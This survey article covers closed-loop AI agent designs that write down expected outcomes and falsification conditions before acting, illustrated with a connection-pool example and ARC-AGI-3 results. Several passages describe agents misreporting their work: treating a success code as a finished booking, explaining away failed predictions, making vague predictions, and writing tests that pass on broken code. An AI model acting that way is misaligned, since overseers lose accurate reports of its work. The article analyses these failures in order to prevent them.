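# Closed-loop architectures for AI agents that test beliefs against observed action outcomes

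## What a closed loop is, and one cycle worked through

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions in an environment, such as a server cluster, a web browser or a game. In most recent agents, a large language model chooses the actions, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and checks. The agent works in a closed loop when the results of its actions affect what it does next. Some closed-loop agents also hold explicit beliefs about the world and test them. Before acting, such an agent writes down the outcome it expects and the result that would count against the belief behind the action. Afterwards, it compares its prediction with the actual outcome and revises the belief if they disagree.

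The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering. A central-heating boiler on a timer runs in open loop. It burns for an hour each morning however warm the house is, because it receives no temperature reading. A thermostat closes the loop by making the burner depend on the room temperature, which the burner itself changes. Open-loop control is inexpensive and works well enough where conditions hardly vary, but it cannot correct its own errors or respond to an open window.

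Software agents easily end up running in open loop. An agent sends a request to a booking service, receives a success code and reports the trip as booked, although the code shows only that the service accepted the request. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) traces such failures to the assumption that "execution equals success". Park would have the agent look for the confirmation email or query the booking's status before treating the trip as booked.

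### Three ways to close the loop

The simplest closed loop feeds each result back to the model as text. *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method that became the usual template for language-model agents, lets the model either act or write a thought at each turn. Formally, the model chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions it can take in its environment and L is the set of all possible text. Thoughts don't change the environment, but the agent logs them with its actions and observations, and the model reads the log before choosing again. The method beat earlier imitation-learning and reinforcement-learning agents by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and by 10 on the shopping task WebShop.

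Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, says that ReAct produces traces people can audit and reduces invented facts by having the agent retrieve evidence. Park objects that the feedback remains ordinary prose, interpreted by the same model that chose the action. ReAct doesn't require the model to commit to an expected result before acting, so the model can interpret any result as consistent with what it already believed.

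A retry loop adds a pass-or-fail check after the agent acts, and if the check fails, the agent tries something else. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) built such an agent in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*. Each step of its plan has a postcondition, and if the postcondition does not hold after the step, the agent abandons the plan and makes a new one. Their motive is that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 30-step task without error only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the 30th power).

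Such a loop can catch only the errors its check tests for. One plan from Lawton and colleagues computes how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance to the Moon. The postcondition on its first step requires only that the agent has a value for his speed, so a wrong value would pass. On 53 questions from the assistant benchmark GAIA, the agent, running on an 8-billion-parameter model, answered 9.4% correctly in a single pass and 13.2% when it could retry over several rounds. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to unreliable web search and poor use of tools.

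In a predictive loop, the agent states the outcome it expects before it acts. *WMLLM* (2026) applies this to optimisation problems, where a model proposes candidate solutions and an evaluator scores them. Before submitting a candidate, the model must write down the scores it expects. A function D then measures the distance between the predicted and true outcomes. The prediction has to come first because a language model that has already seen a result can fluently explain why it was to be expected, whatever the result was.

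WMLLM keeps its picture of the evaluator inside the model, so a bad prediction can't be counted against a written belief. *EvoBelief* (2026) writes its beliefs down as learned rules, and each prediction cites the rules it relies on. After the action, the model reports whether the prediction matched, and ordinary code outside the model decides whether that verdict counts as evidence for any rule. General descriptions of agents tend to assume that something like this is already in place. For example, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) lists among an agent's standard components a monitor that compares actual with predicted outcomes, which works only if the agent has written down a prediction.

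### The partially observable setting

Theorists describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each moment, the world is in a state hidden from the agent. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action (the "Markov" property). The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state, though it seldom reveals that state completely. Rewards attached to states and actions define the agent's goal.

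Since the agent cannot see the state of the world, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state given everything the agent has done and observed so far. After each observation, the agent updates the belief state using Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how probable it made the observation. If the agent's model of the world is right, the belief state is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that the full log of past events would not help the agent choose better. A single belief, such as "the pool is too small", is a statement whose probability can be calculated from the belief state.

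Language-model agents rarely keep such a well-defined belief state. Their log is the history, so in principle it contains everything a belief state does. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that the ReAct template lacks a sufficient statistic and that reasoning over raw text cannot replace one. In practice, though, as Lawton and colleagues describe, the model has to work out its beliefs again from the text at every turn, and may do so differently each time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) takes a middle course. Its forecasting agent carries a probability and written summaries of the evidence from step to step, and the model rewrites both in the same call that chooses the next action. The process resembles a POMDP agent's, but the paper acknowledges that the model just writes a new number without doing Bayesian inference.

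### One cycle: the connection pool

Suppose an agent maintains a web service whose response time has risen to 900 milliseconds. The service keeps a fixed number of open database connections, called a connection pool, and assigns one to each request that needs data. When all the connections are in use, new requests that need data must wait. The agent believes with probability 0.6 that the service is slow because the pool is too small. The remaining 0.4 covers all other causes, such as a badly written query or an overloaded disk.

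The agent proposes to double the pool. It predicts that the response time will drop below 500 ms within ten minutes, and it sets the falsification condition at the same time, so a response time still above 500 ms will count against the belief. If the belief is true, the agent gives the drop a probability of 0.9, because the pool may be so small that even doubling it is not enough. If the belief is false, it gives the drop a probability of 0.2, because traffic may fall or the restart that comes with the change may clear an unrelated fault. The action tests the belief because these two probabilities differ. If both were 0.9, the agent might still have a good reason to act, but it would learn nothing about the pool.

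The proposal then goes to authorisation, which happens outside the agent's reasoning. A written policy or an on-call engineer may make the decision. It involves different questions from the agent's: whether the database server can handle twice the connections, and whether anyone can reverse the change quickly. Nowaczyk describes the same stage for a comparable agent that diagnoses overheating in electric vehicles. The agent suspects that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. A verifier checks this hypothesis against known failure modes, a gateway validates the commands and runs a simulation, and a supervisor authorises a reversible reduction in power only if the simulated risk exceeds a limit. Every step is recorded in a log that nobody can alter. The account ends with the command and a ticket for the operator. It doesn't specify what temperature the vehicle should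 reach afterwards, so the hypothesis about the cells is never tested against the outcome.

In the web service example, the engineer approves the new setting and the harness applies it. The configuration tool returns a success code. An open-loop agent would close the incident at this point, but the predictive agent waits ten minutes, when the monitoring system shows 780 ms. That reading is the observation, not anything the agent writes about it. The harness adds it to the record, which stores the sequence of predictions, approvals, actions and observations and whose entries are never changed. The time has improved by 120 ms, which an agent without a stated threshold could easily count as partial success, but the result is a mismatch because it doesn't meet the condition fixed in advance. Park would have a person or a separate critic make the final confirmation instead of the agent, on the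 principle that "the executor does not approve their own work".

The agent then revises its belief. A time above 500 ms had a 10% chance if the pool was the cause and an 80% chance if it was not, so the belief has to fall well below 0.6. It does not fall to zero, because the agent had allowed for the prediction to fail even if the belief was true. The agent now has more reason to look at slow queries than to enlarge the pool again. Restoring the old pool size would be a new action, with its own prediction and approval.

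Given the same 780 ms result, a ReAct agent would write a thought about it and might reach the same conclusion or double the pool again. A retry loop with "below 500 ms" as its check would register a failure and keep trying fixes. If traffic then dropped in the evening, the check would pass and the loop would stop, with the cause of the slowness as uncertain as before.

### Where the parts come from

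The demand for a falsification condition goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) that a single observation can contradict a general law but no number of them can prove it. Popper therefore counted a theory as scientific only if it rules out something that could be observed. The belief about the pool rules out no particular observation until it is paired with a prediction. Even then, the 780 ms reading does not refute the belief outright. Popper knew that statements of probability rule out no result absolutely, and proposed treating sufficiently improbable results as excluded by convention.

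Robots were checking the effects of their actions by 1972. STRIPS, a planner written at the Stanford Research Institute for the robot Shakey, described each action by the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action adds or deletes. These descriptions are in effect predictions. Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson paired STRIPS with an execution monitor, PLANEX, which checked before each step for the latest point in the plan whose conditions the current situation met. PLANEX could then skip a step that chance had made unnecessary, repeat one that had failed, or call for a new plan if no point matched. It corrected the robot's record of the current situation but did not change the action descriptions.

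Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalized in the 1990s, made beliefs an explicit part of the program. The agent revises its beliefs from new perceptions, forms desires (possible goals) from those beliefs, commits to some of these desires as intentions, and acts on the intentions. Nowaczyk values the commitment most, because a BDI agent keeps to a plan while its conditions hold instead of replanning at every disturbance. No step in the cycle requires the agent to state what it expects to see.

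Goal-driven autonomy added that step around 2010. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha tried a version in a naval strategy simulation. Its planner produces a list of expected states along with the plan. A detector compares these expectations with events, another component looks for an explanation of any discrepancy, and the agent may then adopt a new goal. This comes closest to the loop in the pool example, although in goal-driven autonomy a surprise served mainly to change the agent's goal.

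### ARC-AGI-3 and its efficiency score

Much of the recent evidence on such loops comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026 and describes it in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five action keys, an undo key and the option of selecting a cell, but is not given instructions or told the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. To do well, a player must find out what the actions do, infer what counts as winning, and plan.

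The games are good for studying prediction because nothing moves between turns, so any change on the screen results from the player's action. The operations agent, by contrast, can never be sure that the traffic stayed the same while it waited.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For a level that people complete in h actions and the agent in a actions,

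level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives a maximum of 1.15 per level, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, applies the cap after squaring.

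A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For example, if an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3 of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions as the baseline on level 4 and never finishes level 5, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The maximum for completing only the first four levels is 10/15, or about 67%. The benchmark score is the average over games.

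Only moves that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning, tool calls and simulations inside the agent don't count, so an agent can improve its RHAE score by thinking at length before each move, however much computation that takes. This suits predictive loops very well, but a high score doesn't show that they use little computation.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human baseline comes from 458 first-time players tested across 135 games at a centre in San Francisco. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts when an even number finished. An earlier version used the second-best player's count, so one lucky run could set the baseline. When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two people solved each one. Many players did not solve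 the games they tried; for example, only 2 of 14 completed the game bp35.

When the benchmark appeared, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with a standard harness that carries forward the model's own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. Such a set is a world model in the sense that an agent can use it to predict the effects of its actions. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for its successor GPT-6.2 Astra with a special setup, and 72.56% for the winner of the separate competition for systems that run offline. Another competition entry, described in Frieder (2026),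 *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules.

Scores also depend on which games an agent played. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are used to test models through an external interface, and 55 are reserved for the competition. The public games are easier, and developers can tune a harness to them. In one early trial, a purpose-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard for this reason. Academic groups generally cannot access the other games, so work such as *Schema* (2026) reports results on the 25 public games and their 183 levels.

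## How an agent stores its beliefs

The operations agent in the pool example could store its belief that the pool is too small as a remark in the conversation, an entry marked "assumed" in a notes file, the same entry with a confidence of 0.6, or part of a program that computes response time from pool size and traffic. The choice determines how much of the belief ordinary code can test without relying on the language model's judgment.

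### Free text and structured notes

Storing beliefs as free text needs no setup because the log already exists. Code can search the log but can't identify which sentences the agent still believes, so the model must restate a belief before it can be tested. Early findings also become harder to pick out as the log grows. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) attributes ReAct agents' poor results on questions that combine facts from several documents to this problem. A ReAct agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 54.6% of two-step questions and 42.0% of four-step questions.

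Liu's alternative, SLEUTH, makes the model rewrite three lists after every action. The first holds confirmed facts, each with its source. The second holds hypotheses, each with a confidence level and the facts for and against it. The third holds open questions, each with a search that might settle it, and the agent acts on the most pressing one. SLEUTH answered 53.1% of the four-step questions. An unstructured scratchpad brought no improvement (41.7%), while a list of sourced facts alone reached 49.9%. But SLEUTH's gain over ReAct was about 11 or 12 points at every question length, so buried findings can't be the main reason longer questions are harder.

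The lists made runs 1.33 to 1.5 times as expensive as ReAct. They also led the agent to keep checking. Without a limit on checking, it ran out of turns on 24.7% of the four-step questions, and in 92% of those cases the right answer was already in its history. Liu therefore added a message at turn 14 of 20 telling the agent to answer from its notes, which raised the score from 49.1% to 53.1%.

Code can check that all the lists are present and that each fact has a cited source, but not whether the source supports the fact. SLEUTH never retracts a confirmed fact, so a misleading one stays "confirmed" until the run ends.

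Labels can also disappear or be ignored. Some memory products condense conversations into short facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations in which someone mentions that Alice is an administrator. Alice had since lost that role, but the conversations didn't include the change. Both products stored an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted, with no sign of its age. An access-control agent that relied on it wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

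In a separate test, Kwon put an "unverified" label on an outdated clearance. Wrong grants fell from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but stayed at 77% with two older models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. Explicitly telling the agents to distrust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but they then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. They decided correctly once they could look Alice up in a reliable directory.

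It is therefore safer for the harness to act on the label, for instance by requiring a fresh check before any action that depends on an entry labelled as assumed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reduces the number of such checks by storing the reasons for each verdict. This was nearly as safe as checking everything, with 37% fewer verification calls, but only to the extent that the agent had written its reasons down.

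### Entries with probabilities

Code can update a belief that is stored with a probability. For example, if the harness stores a probability of 0.6 together with the chance of a fast response under each explanation, it can apply Bayes' rule itself. Over many beliefs, it can also compare the stated probabilities with how often the beliefs turned out to be true.

The accuracy of Bayesian updating depends on its inputs. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that uses this method on part of LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The memory did no better than keeping the latest statement, because LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory evidence of low reliability. It did better on a test built around contradictions and outdated facts, once each observation came with a reliability estimate based on how confidently the speaker had worded it.

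An agent can avoid guessed probabilities by counting. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe a system for ARC-AGI-3 that holds its beliefs as prose, as counts and as a Python program. The counts show what happened to each type of object after each action in each context. If the agent has seen a combination n times, its probability for effect e is

q(e) = (α + C(e)) / (mα + n),

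where C(e) is the number of times e occurred, m is the number of effects the system distinguishes, and α is a constant that keeps unseen effects above zero.

Suppose the agent has pressed "right" ten times, and the player moved six times and stayed put four times. With α = 1 and two possible effects, the probability of moving is 7/12, or about 0.58. The same action in the same state always has the same result, because the games are deterministic, so a mixed record suggests that the agent's description of the situation leaves something out.

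The system uses normalised entropy to measure how mixed the record is, with 1 meaning all effects are equally likely and 0 meaning one is certain. Here it is 0.98. The system then looks for a feature that separates the cases, such as a wall to the player's right. If that feature puts all six moves in one group and all four failures in the other, the average entropy falls to 0.59, and more observations of the same kind would bring it closer to 0. Code recalculates this drop from the record before accepting the feature.

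High entropy can also result from too few observations, a hidden variable or a mistake in tracking objects, and the agent can't tell which from the entropy alone. The counts are also coarse. They record that the player's position changed but not by how much, so the agent needs the program to plan a route.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% and completed 20 of the 25 public games. Without the counts, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. Courtis and colleagues compared the two versions on nine games in which they completed different numbers of levels. The full version discovered 920 distinct effects, and the version without the counts discovered 449. The latter's programs still reproduced 96.4% of the effects it had seen, so the counts helped mainly by directing the agent to actions it had not yet tried.

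In a test on five games, agents without the prose needed more actions, tokens and rounds of reprogramming per completed level. They often failed on behaviour they had seen only a few times and could explain in several ways. OPINE-World can record several explanations in its prose, but has to choose one for its program.

### Beliefs as a program

An executable world model is a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state. WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) established the basic method for language-model agents, in which the agent writes the program, tests it against experience, repairs it and plans with it. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ARC-AGI-3.

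In a simple example game, a player moves along a row of cells with a wall at column 5. The agent has pressed "right" three times. The player moved from column 2 to 3, then to 4, and then stayed there.

The agent first needs a transition function. Twin starts with one that returns every state unchanged. The harness replays the record by passing each recorded state and action to the function and comparing the output with the recorded next state. The first entry already fails, because the function predicts column 2 and the record has column 3. The agent repairs the function so that "right" adds one to the column. On the next replay, the first two entries pass and the third fails, since the function now predicts column 5. The agent re-examines the screen, notices the wall and adds a condition:

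```
def step(column, action):
    if action == "right" and not wall_at(column + 1):
        return column + 1
    return column
```

To pass the replay test, the agent's transition function T must satisfy T(s, a) = s′ for every recorded state s, action a and next state s′. The harness reruns all the entries after each repair because a change that fixes one rule may break another.

The agent can then plan without making moves in the real game. Twin uses breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of one move inside the program, then all sequences of two, and so on, normally up to eight moves or 20,000 states. It carries out the resulting plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction. The mispredicted transition is added to the record, and the harness blocks further moves until the program again reproduces every recorded transition.

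Other systems test the program differently. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) turns recorded transitions into unit tests, which are small automatic checks of code, and sends failures back to the model until every test passes. *PatchWorld* (2026) corrects the program's state with the logged observation before each replayed action. It also runs the program from its own predictions, so that small errors accumulate and become visible.

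Code can test far more of a program than of notes, because every recorded action is a test case. But maintaining a program takes many more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Twin processed about 224,000 tokens per game action, compared with 48,000 for the same coding agent without the Twin harness. Twin took about half as many actions, so its total token use was 2.4 times as high.

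Exact replay also depends on an environment whose state is visible and whose outcomes are repeatable. Twin's function takes only the current screen as input, so it cannot represent a variable that never appears on screen. The operations agent could not use exact replay, because response times vary even when nothing important has changed. It would have to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

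### What a perfect replay leaves open

In the row game, a function that always stops the player at column 4, whether or not a wall is there, also matches all three entries in the record. So does a program that looks up each recorded transition in a table. Replaying the record cannot distinguish the three programs because they all reproduce it, but they make different predictions for a level with the wall at column 7.

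After each game, Skoutnev and colleagues compared the agent's final program with the real game on actions that the agent had never taken from the states it had visited. The programs reproduced 99.4% of recorded transitions but only 70.1% of the 20,790 new ones. In the game wa30, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but only 9.9% of the new ones.

In these figures, a prediction counts as wrong if even one of its 4,096 cells is wrong. In another game, nearly all the errors were in a progress bar at the bottom of the screen. Twin still completed wa30, presumably because it checks every move and repairs the program as it goes. An agent that relied on the same program for a long plan without checking would have run into problems.

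A single missing rule can matter more than a program's overall accuracy suggests. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied programs that a language model had written from a game's rules and that had passed a test on randomly played games. One rule, a tiebreak, decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without this rule could pass the test with 100% accuracy. A stand-in that also lacked it won 40.4% of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for a player with the full rules.

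If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, a test of N games misses the rule with probability (1 − r)^N. A test of 40 games would miss the tiebreak rule 36% of the time, and a test of 100 games about 8%. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the harm that lacking the rule would cause to get the expected harm. The formula assumes that the games are random and independent, whereas a closed-loop agent tests its program on the record of its own play. That record is more relevant to what the agent will do next, but it can't reveal a rule the agent has never triggered.

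Holding back part of the record helps to some extent. *Mind-Studio* (2026) chooses between candidate programs by testing them on recorded transitions that were held back. A lookup table would fail on transitions it didn't contain, but a program that lacks a rule would still pass if none of the held-back transitions involved that rule.

Replay is an even weaker test of beliefs about what counts as winning. Every action provides evidence about how the game works, but only completing a level confirms the goal. Before then, code can do little more than reject proposed goals that the agent has already reached without winning. Even so, Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed.

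### Rodionov's combined agent

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) reported one of the first full systems of this kind for the benchmark. It is built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit files and run programs. The agent fills in templates for the game's rules, the conversion between screens and internal states, and a planner. A verifier replays past attempts through the resulting model, and another program carries out plans and stops at the first mismatch. A controller repeatedly asks the agent to replace special cases with general rules, on the theory that simpler models are more likely to hold in new levels.

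The agent scored 58.12% and completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.29% and 8 games with GPT-5.4. Results for individual games varied widely. On ft09, for example, the agent scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but 57.8% with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settled on a wrong model of a game too early and kept refining it without considering alternatives. Replay does not prevent this, because an agent can always add another exception to make a wrong model fit the record.

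The study could not show which parts of the system were responsible for the scores, since all of them were present in every run.

### Four variants compared

Rodionov's second study, from July 2026, took the system apart. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions, each of which adds something to the one before:

- The text version must keep a written description of the game.
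- The executable version must also maintain a program that models the game, along with planning code.
- The simplification version also receives regular prompts to make its model simpler and more general.
- The verification version also receives fixed templates and verifier programs, and its model must reproduce the recorded screens exactly.

All four versions could run Python, so even the text version could write short scripts, but it was not required to maintain a simulator.

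The verifier starts each recorded attempt from its initial state and runs all its actions through the model in order. After every action, it compares every cell of the predicted screen with the real one. An early error can therefore make all the later predictions wrong, whereas Twin's test starts afresh at each transition. The prompts included an instruction to run the verifier after every change, but nothing enforced it.

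Rodionov ran each version with two models and two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "xhigh", which control how much a model reasons before it acts. The scores are RHAE averages over the 25 public games, in per cent:

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | With simplification | With simplification and verification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
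| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The model and effort setting affected the score more than the form of the beliefs did. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.36% in the weakest setting to 72.52% in the strongest. The best and worst versions within a setting differed by 5 to 14.5 points.

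Text beat the plain executable version in three of the four settings. The difference was negligible for GPT-5.4 at high effort, 7.69 points for GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 2.81 points for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Rodionov suggests that building a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification improved on the plain executable version in every setting except the weakest, where repeated rewriting may have damaged models that were still incomplete.

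The verification version came first in every setting, though by less than two points in two of them. Weighted by price, it used 1.82 to 3.26 times as many tokens as the text version. The ratio was highest for GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, where the verification version scored 2.27 points higher than the text version.

Each version played each game only once per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to luck. In one game, with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the verification version scored 4.76% and the text version 90.56%. A perfect score in that game would have raised the verification version's average by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the next-best version in two of the four settings.

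The study also didn't test verification without simplification. The verification version had templates and helper programs too, so replay alone may not explain its lead. All the games tested were public, so the results may not carry over to the reserved ones.

A follow-up with the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol compared only the text and verification versions, both with an updated harness. At xhigh effort, the verification version scored 98.97% and completed all 183 levels, while the text version scored 92.34% and left five unfinished. At the higher "max" setting, both completed every level, with the verification version scoring 98.77% and the text version 95.97%. At that setting, the text version took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, and its token cost was less than a third of the verification version's.

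Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games, so its training data may include them. Skoutnev and colleagues give the model's training cutoff as February 2026, a month before the games' release, which makes this less likely.

Twin used the same model as the follow-up and scored 93.3%, compared with 61.1% for Codex without the Twin harness. Skoutnev and colleagues credit the harness with the difference. However, Rodionov's text version came within a point of Twin at xhigh effort without having to maintain a simulator. The two set-ups differ in their prompts and limits, but careful notes and good prompting may achieve much of Twin's advantage over plain Codex. *Tycho* (2026) accordingly makes the executable model optional. It found that repairing this model automatically made it more exact but led to lower scores than repairing it at the agent's request.

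## Writing the prediction and the falsification condition before acting

A world model written as a program can compute a prediction for any proposed action, but an agent that holds its beliefs as text has to write each prediction separately. Each written prediction needs enough detail for someone else to decide later whether it came true.

### The parts of a prediction

For the connection pool, a complete prediction has six parts:

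| Part | In the pool example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Average response time over one minute | The agent picks whichever figure improved |
| Expected range | Below 500 ms | Any improvement counts as success |
| Deadline | Ten minutes after the change | The agent waits until traffic falls |
| Source of the reading | The monitoring system | The agent relies on the tool's success code |
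| Belief at stake | The pool is too small | Nobody knows which belief to revise |
| Result that counts against the belief | Above 500 ms at the deadline | The agent explains the failure away |

Existing agents usually write down only some of these. *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes robot programs that make a prediction for each subgoal, such as opening a drawer. Each prediction contains code that measures a quantity (how far the handle has moved), along with the ranges expected after success and after the most likely failure. The prediction doesn't name a belief, so when it fails, the robot redoes the step without changing its beliefs about the world. Predictions in *EvoBelief* do cite the rules they are based on, and the agent must also state an observable change and any critical unknown.

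A prediction differs from a goal, which describes what the agent wants. If the operator wants a response time of 300 ms, a drop to 450 ms fulfils the prediction but not the goal. A precondition must hold before the action. For example, the database server must have room for twice the connections. A success test checks whether the task is finished, whereas an agent can correctly predict a failure. For example, a programmer who has not yet fixed a bug expects the test for it to fail. *EvoBelief* has separate fields for feasibility, progress towards the goal and the expected outcome.

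### Results that separate rival beliefs

Suppose the agent predicts that the configuration tool will report twice as many connections after the change. This will almost certainly come true whether or not the small pool caused the slowness, so it tests nothing. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, measures how much a result can teach:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the belief is true) / P(result if it is false).

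The agent starts with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the tool's report has a probability of 0.99 whether or not the belief is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1.5. A response time above 500 ms has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth. An agent choosing between tests would look for likelihood ratios far from 1.

A single threshold treats 505 ms and 780 ms alike, although 505 ms may reflect only ordinary variation. The agent can instead divide the range above 500 ms in two. The following probabilities are illustrative but agree with the earlier ones:

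| Response time at the deadline | If the pool is the cause | If it is not | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 500 ms | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 500 to 650 ms | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| Above 650 ms | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

A reading in the middle band hardly changes the odds, so the agent can decide in advance to treat such a reading as inconclusive and measure again. The observed 780 ms still counts against the belief. The agent must also fix the band's limits beforehand, because otherwise it could widen the band afterwards and call any mismatch inconclusive.

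The agent also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Wang and colleagues' robot programs return "unknown" when, for instance, something blocks the camera's view of the drawer, and then continue as if there had been no prediction.

### Fixing the text before the action

Scientists face the same temptation to fit an explanation to a result, so some preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned experiments before collecting data. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes preregistration for AI research and says that it lets reviewers distinguish predictions from explanations formed afterwards. An agent's harness can similarly store the prediction in the record before it releases the action. It should then compare the outcome with the stored text, not with the agent's later account of what it expected.

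*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of committing to a prediction before acting. Its procedure, BLACKSWAN, applies whenever an agent is about to change a user's data. The model first states what the change itself should accomplish, leaving aside the rest of the task, so that unfinished work elsewhere doesn't count against a sound action. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong and looks for evidence of each, using only read-only commands. If it confirms any of them, it withholds the action and drafts another. Suspicions that only execution could settle do not block the action.

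Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to split a dinner bill among those who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. It is more likely to find the message if it searches for ways the action could be wrong.

They compared four versions of the procedure on the harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web applications:

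| What the model looks for | List fixed before checking | No list; doubts formed while checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors instead of support added 5.6 points when the model settled its list of things to check before it started checking, and almost nothing otherwise. Oh and colleagues attribute this to a model's tendency, when it raises and checks doubts at the same time, to raise those it expects to dismiss easily. However, the versions with a fixed list also had to write it out in full, and that alone may have helped. The experiment concerns evidence gathered before an action, so it only indirectly supports committing early to a prediction about the action's outcome.

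### Empty predictions

An agent can fill in every field of a prediction without risking being wrong, most simply by being vague. In the pool example, "Performance should improve" would have come true. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) studies systems that make their claims less specific when the evidence is thin, and warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system look trustworthy. It therefore recommends reporting both how specific the claims remain and how well the evidence supports them.

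Free text also makes scoring harder. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent's description of the next observation captures the effect of its action. Such a judge can recognise a correct paraphrase, but its scores depend on how much vagueness it accepts.

Other predictions are precise but trivial. A software test is a written expectation about what code will do, and it can easily be trivial in this way. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), the benchmark replaced the body of a mail-handling function with a line that returns 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test asserting that the result was 0, a call counter was at 0 and the message list had two entries. All three hold for the broken function, so the test could not detect the change.

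Even careful authors write tests that pass without checking anything. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports 14 in its own test suite, three of them security checks. Some put the check inside a loop over a list, so it never runs when the list is empty. Others collect all violations and pass if there are none, which is also the case when the list is empty. The first scanner written to find these tests detected only one of the two forms.

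Code can catch the more obvious cases. *ProgramBench* (2026) flags tests that contain no assertion, that accept either of two outcomes, or that check only whether a program exited normally. A harness could apply similar rules to predictions, though they would not catch a precise prediction that is true under every rival belief.

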